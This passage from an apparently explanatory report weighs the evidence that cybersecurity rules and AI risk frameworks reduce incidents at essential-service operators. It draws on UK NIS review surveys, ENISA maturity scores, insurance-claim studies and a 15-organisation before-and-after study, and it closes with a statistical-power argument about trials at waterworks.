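One plausible explanation is that the best safeguards are the hardest to put in place. Another is that practitioners overrate safeguards whose failings they have never experienced. Neither explanation is certain, because the sample was small and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that publishing a list of good safeguards is enough to get them installed.

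### What operators report about security rules

The UK has had binding cybersecurity rules for essential services, including energy, water and transport, since May 2018, so it has had more time to look for results than anyone working on AI frameworks. The UK Government invited all 605 regulated organisations to answer a survey for its 2022 *Second Post Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018*, but only 82 (14%) responded. Of these, 68 were operators of essential services and the rest were digital companies such as cloud providers.

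Among the 68 operators, 28% had introduced new security policies since the rules began and 51% had strengthened existing ones. Board support had grown at 71% of them, and 62% had updated how they handle incidents. The regulators also reported more interest from boards and more spending on security. This is reasonable evidence that the rules changed decisions at some operators.

The survey is much weaker evidence about operators in general, because those that had done a lot of work were probably more willing to answer it. The 71% amounts to 48 operators, or 11% of the 436 that the rules covered, and the survey has no data on operators that did not respond. The government also pointed out that only 33% of all British businesses had a formal policy on cyber risk. That comparison makes the rules look too effective, because 65 of the 68 operators that responded were large organisations and most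 businesses are small.

Operators officially reported 13 incidents in 2019 and 12 in 2020, some of which may not have been cyber incidents. This drop is too small to show a real decline. If incidents occur at random, the count would have had to fall to about four before chance became an unlikely explanation. The legal definition of a reportable incident also covered only a small share of the incidents that threatened essential services, and some organisations may not have reported incidents for fear of a fine.

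The UK Government accepted that it could not measure the rules' effect on incidents, because it had no good way to estimate how many would have happened without them. It still judged the rules to be "largely working successfully". That fairly describes the effort some operators made, but nobody knows whether that effort prevented any incidents.

*NIS360*, a more recent report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, rated the maturity of 22 sectors and subsectors, meaning how well each manages cyber risk (Skritaite, Philippou and Komzaite-Kraujale, 2026). About 300 companies and 100 national authorities answered its surveys between June and October 2025. Maturity was rising overall. Electricity was among the most mature sectors, while drinking water and waste water were among the least. Both water sectors have entered what ENISA calls the risk zone, where a sector's importance exceeds its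 preparedness, partly because other sectors improved and raised the average.

The details are worrying for anyone who relies on a water company's fallback:

- Most water companies either did not check whether their safeguards worked or checked only to a limited extent.
- Nearly two-thirds ran no security training for staff or managers.
- About a third had no arrangements for responding to an incident, or had never tested them.
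- Nearly half had no plans for business continuity and disaster recovery, or had never tested them.

National authorities agreed that water companies often do no such tests. Companies have little reason to understate their testing, so they are unlikely to do much more of it than reported.

Rules do seem to lead organisations to spend on cybersecurity. In a separate ENISA survey that Skritaite and colleagues cite, 70% of organisations gave compliance as the main reason for this spending, and 35% said that they now detected incidents faster. All of this is self-reported, though, and companies' accounts do not always match those of their supervisors. For example, cloud and data-centre companies suggested that they tested their incident plans regularly, but the authorities had not seen this in their supervision.

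ENISA adjusts its scores when such accounts conflict, which is sensible but makes the scores depend more on its own judgement. ENISA also counts the quality of a sector's legislation as part of its maturity, so a good new law could raise the score before any company changed its behaviour. Because the scores measure preparedness, a sector's score could rise even while it suffered more attacks.

### Safeguards and insurance claims

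Insurers have better data on harm, because a claim usually means somebody lost money. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour (2023) collected 18 studies that compared real organisations' safeguards with what later happened to those organisations. Eleven came from industry, many of them from insurers and brokers, and seven came from academics.

The two safeguards that most consistently ranked highest were reducing the attack surface (the parts of a network that an attacker can reach) and installing security updates quickly. In a study by the insurance broker Marsh, organisations that hardened their systems were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. The next best safeguard, tighter management of powerful accounts, scored 2.92 on the same measure.

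The results for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, were much less consistent. Microsoft found that it made attackers 99% less likely to take over an individual account. In Marsh's study of whole organisations, it had the smallest effect of 11 safeguards, with a score of 1.44. The difference may be because some organisations applied it to only some accounts, or because Marsh's clients faced more skilled attackers.

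Woods and Seymour conclude from results like these that how an organisation runs a safeguard matters more than whether it has one. They therefore doubt that laws requiring particular safeguards will reduce risk. This is a serious problem for frameworks audited by checklist, because a fallback that exists only on paper would pass.

The main threat to these conclusions is that organisations with good safeguards differ from others in many ways. One study found that 69% of ransomware victims that used multi-factor authentication paid to unlock their data, compared with 81% of those that did not use it. This extra login check does not help restore data, so the likely explanation is that well-run organisations have both the check and good recovery plans. A badly run organisation that added only the check might gain very little.

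Commercial interests are another concern because most of the industry studies had no outside review like a journal's, and some vendors evaluated their own products. Woods and Seymour reasonably take comfort that the best safeguards were routine work and not something an insurer or vendor can sell. But many researchers scanned networks from outside, where exposed systems and missing updates are easy to see. Few studies measured safeguards deep inside a plant, so those safeguards had less chance of ranking highly.

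A waterworks should also apply the ranking in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* with care, because operational technology is harder to update than office computers, as ENISA notes. Staff should install urgent server fixes quickly, but test a new version of the dosing model before installing it. None of the 18 studies compared organisations that followed an AI framework with organisations that did not.

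### Fifteen organisations, before and after

The closest thing to a test of a whole framework comes from Corona-Fraga and colleagues, who tried out their likelihood score at 15 organisations between August 2024 and August 2025. Each organisation measured its weaknesses and then made changes, such as registering unknown devices, cutting the number of powerful accounts and recording more activity in its logs. The researchers counted the incidents that needed a formal response in the six months before and after. Adding up their figures by sector gives:

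| Sector | Organisations | Share of devices with logging, before | Incidents before | Incidents after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4 | Under 76% to under 91% | 69 | 65 | 6% |
| Healthcare | 3 | Under 45% | 80 | 43 | 46% |
| Manufacturing | 4 | Under 40% | 117 | 67 | 43% |
| Higher education | 2 | Under 30% | 61 | 34 | 44% |
| Public administration | 2 | Under 20% | 79 | 40 | 49% |

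Incidents fell from 406 to 249 in total, and by an average of 35% per organisation. The median time to detect and deal with an incident fell from 19 hours to 14. If the framework caused even half of this improvement, it would be well worth the effort for most organisations.

But there was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the fall would have happened anyway. The six months before and after cover different parts of the year. Organisations are also more likely to seek help after an unusually bad spell, and their next six months tend to look better whatever they do.

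Changes in logging also make the results harder to interpret. Incidents fell by more than 40% in the sectors that had recorded little at the start, and hardly at all in finance, which already had good logs. Banks may have had less room to improve. But the other organisations were counting incidents very differently by the end, and the researchers think this explains part of the fall. The change could also have raised the count, since better logs should reveal incidents that staff would once have missed.

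Corona-Fraga and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They add that any organised effort to find and fix weaknesses might have worked as well as theirs. None of the 15 was a power, water or transport operator, and the score did not measure AI failures.

### Unproven, or too new to judge

No published study seems to show that operators who use an AI risk framework have fewer AI failures in power, water or transport. On one reading, the frameworks are unproven, and an operator should be wary of spending heavily on them. Assessments also take up time that engineers could spend on drills or a second analyser. The federal agencies' assessments and the water companies' untested plans suggest that people may complete the descriptive parts of a framework but leave out the parts most likely to prevent harm.

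Alternatively, the frameworks may be too new, and serious incidents too rare, for anyone to have detected a benefit. NIST's AI framework is less than four years old, the joint guidance on operational technology is about a year old, and the EU's high-risk duties do not apply yet.

Harmful events may be too rare for a trial to detect even a large effect. If a framework halved the rate of harm, researchers would need about 46 harmful events among the operators that did not use it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of statistical significance. At the invented rate of 0.002 harmful events a year for each waterworks, a trial with 20 works in each group would take 1,150 years. If the researchers counted unsafe doses instead, at two a year for each works, the trial would take about 14 months. A real trial would have to run longer, because one fouled probe or faulty update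 can cause many unsafe doses at once.

Both readings fit the lack of evidence on incidents, but rarity does not explain why so many water companies have never tested their recovery plans, which they could do at any time. Waiting alone will not settle the matter. Nearly four years after the UK's security rules came into force, the government found that it could not measure their effect because it had no usable baseline. Officials then planned to collect yearly figures on incidents, audits and improvement plans before the next review, due in 2027.

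Operators that adopt an AI framework could avoid that mistake by counting incidents before they start using it. Corona-Fraga and colleagues recommend a design in which organisations start at different times. The vendor's forty customers could adopt a framework in four groups of ten, one group each quarter, so that works that had started could be compared with those still waiting. All forty would need to record unsafe doses in the same way, beginning at least a year before the first group started, so that the records included a winter.
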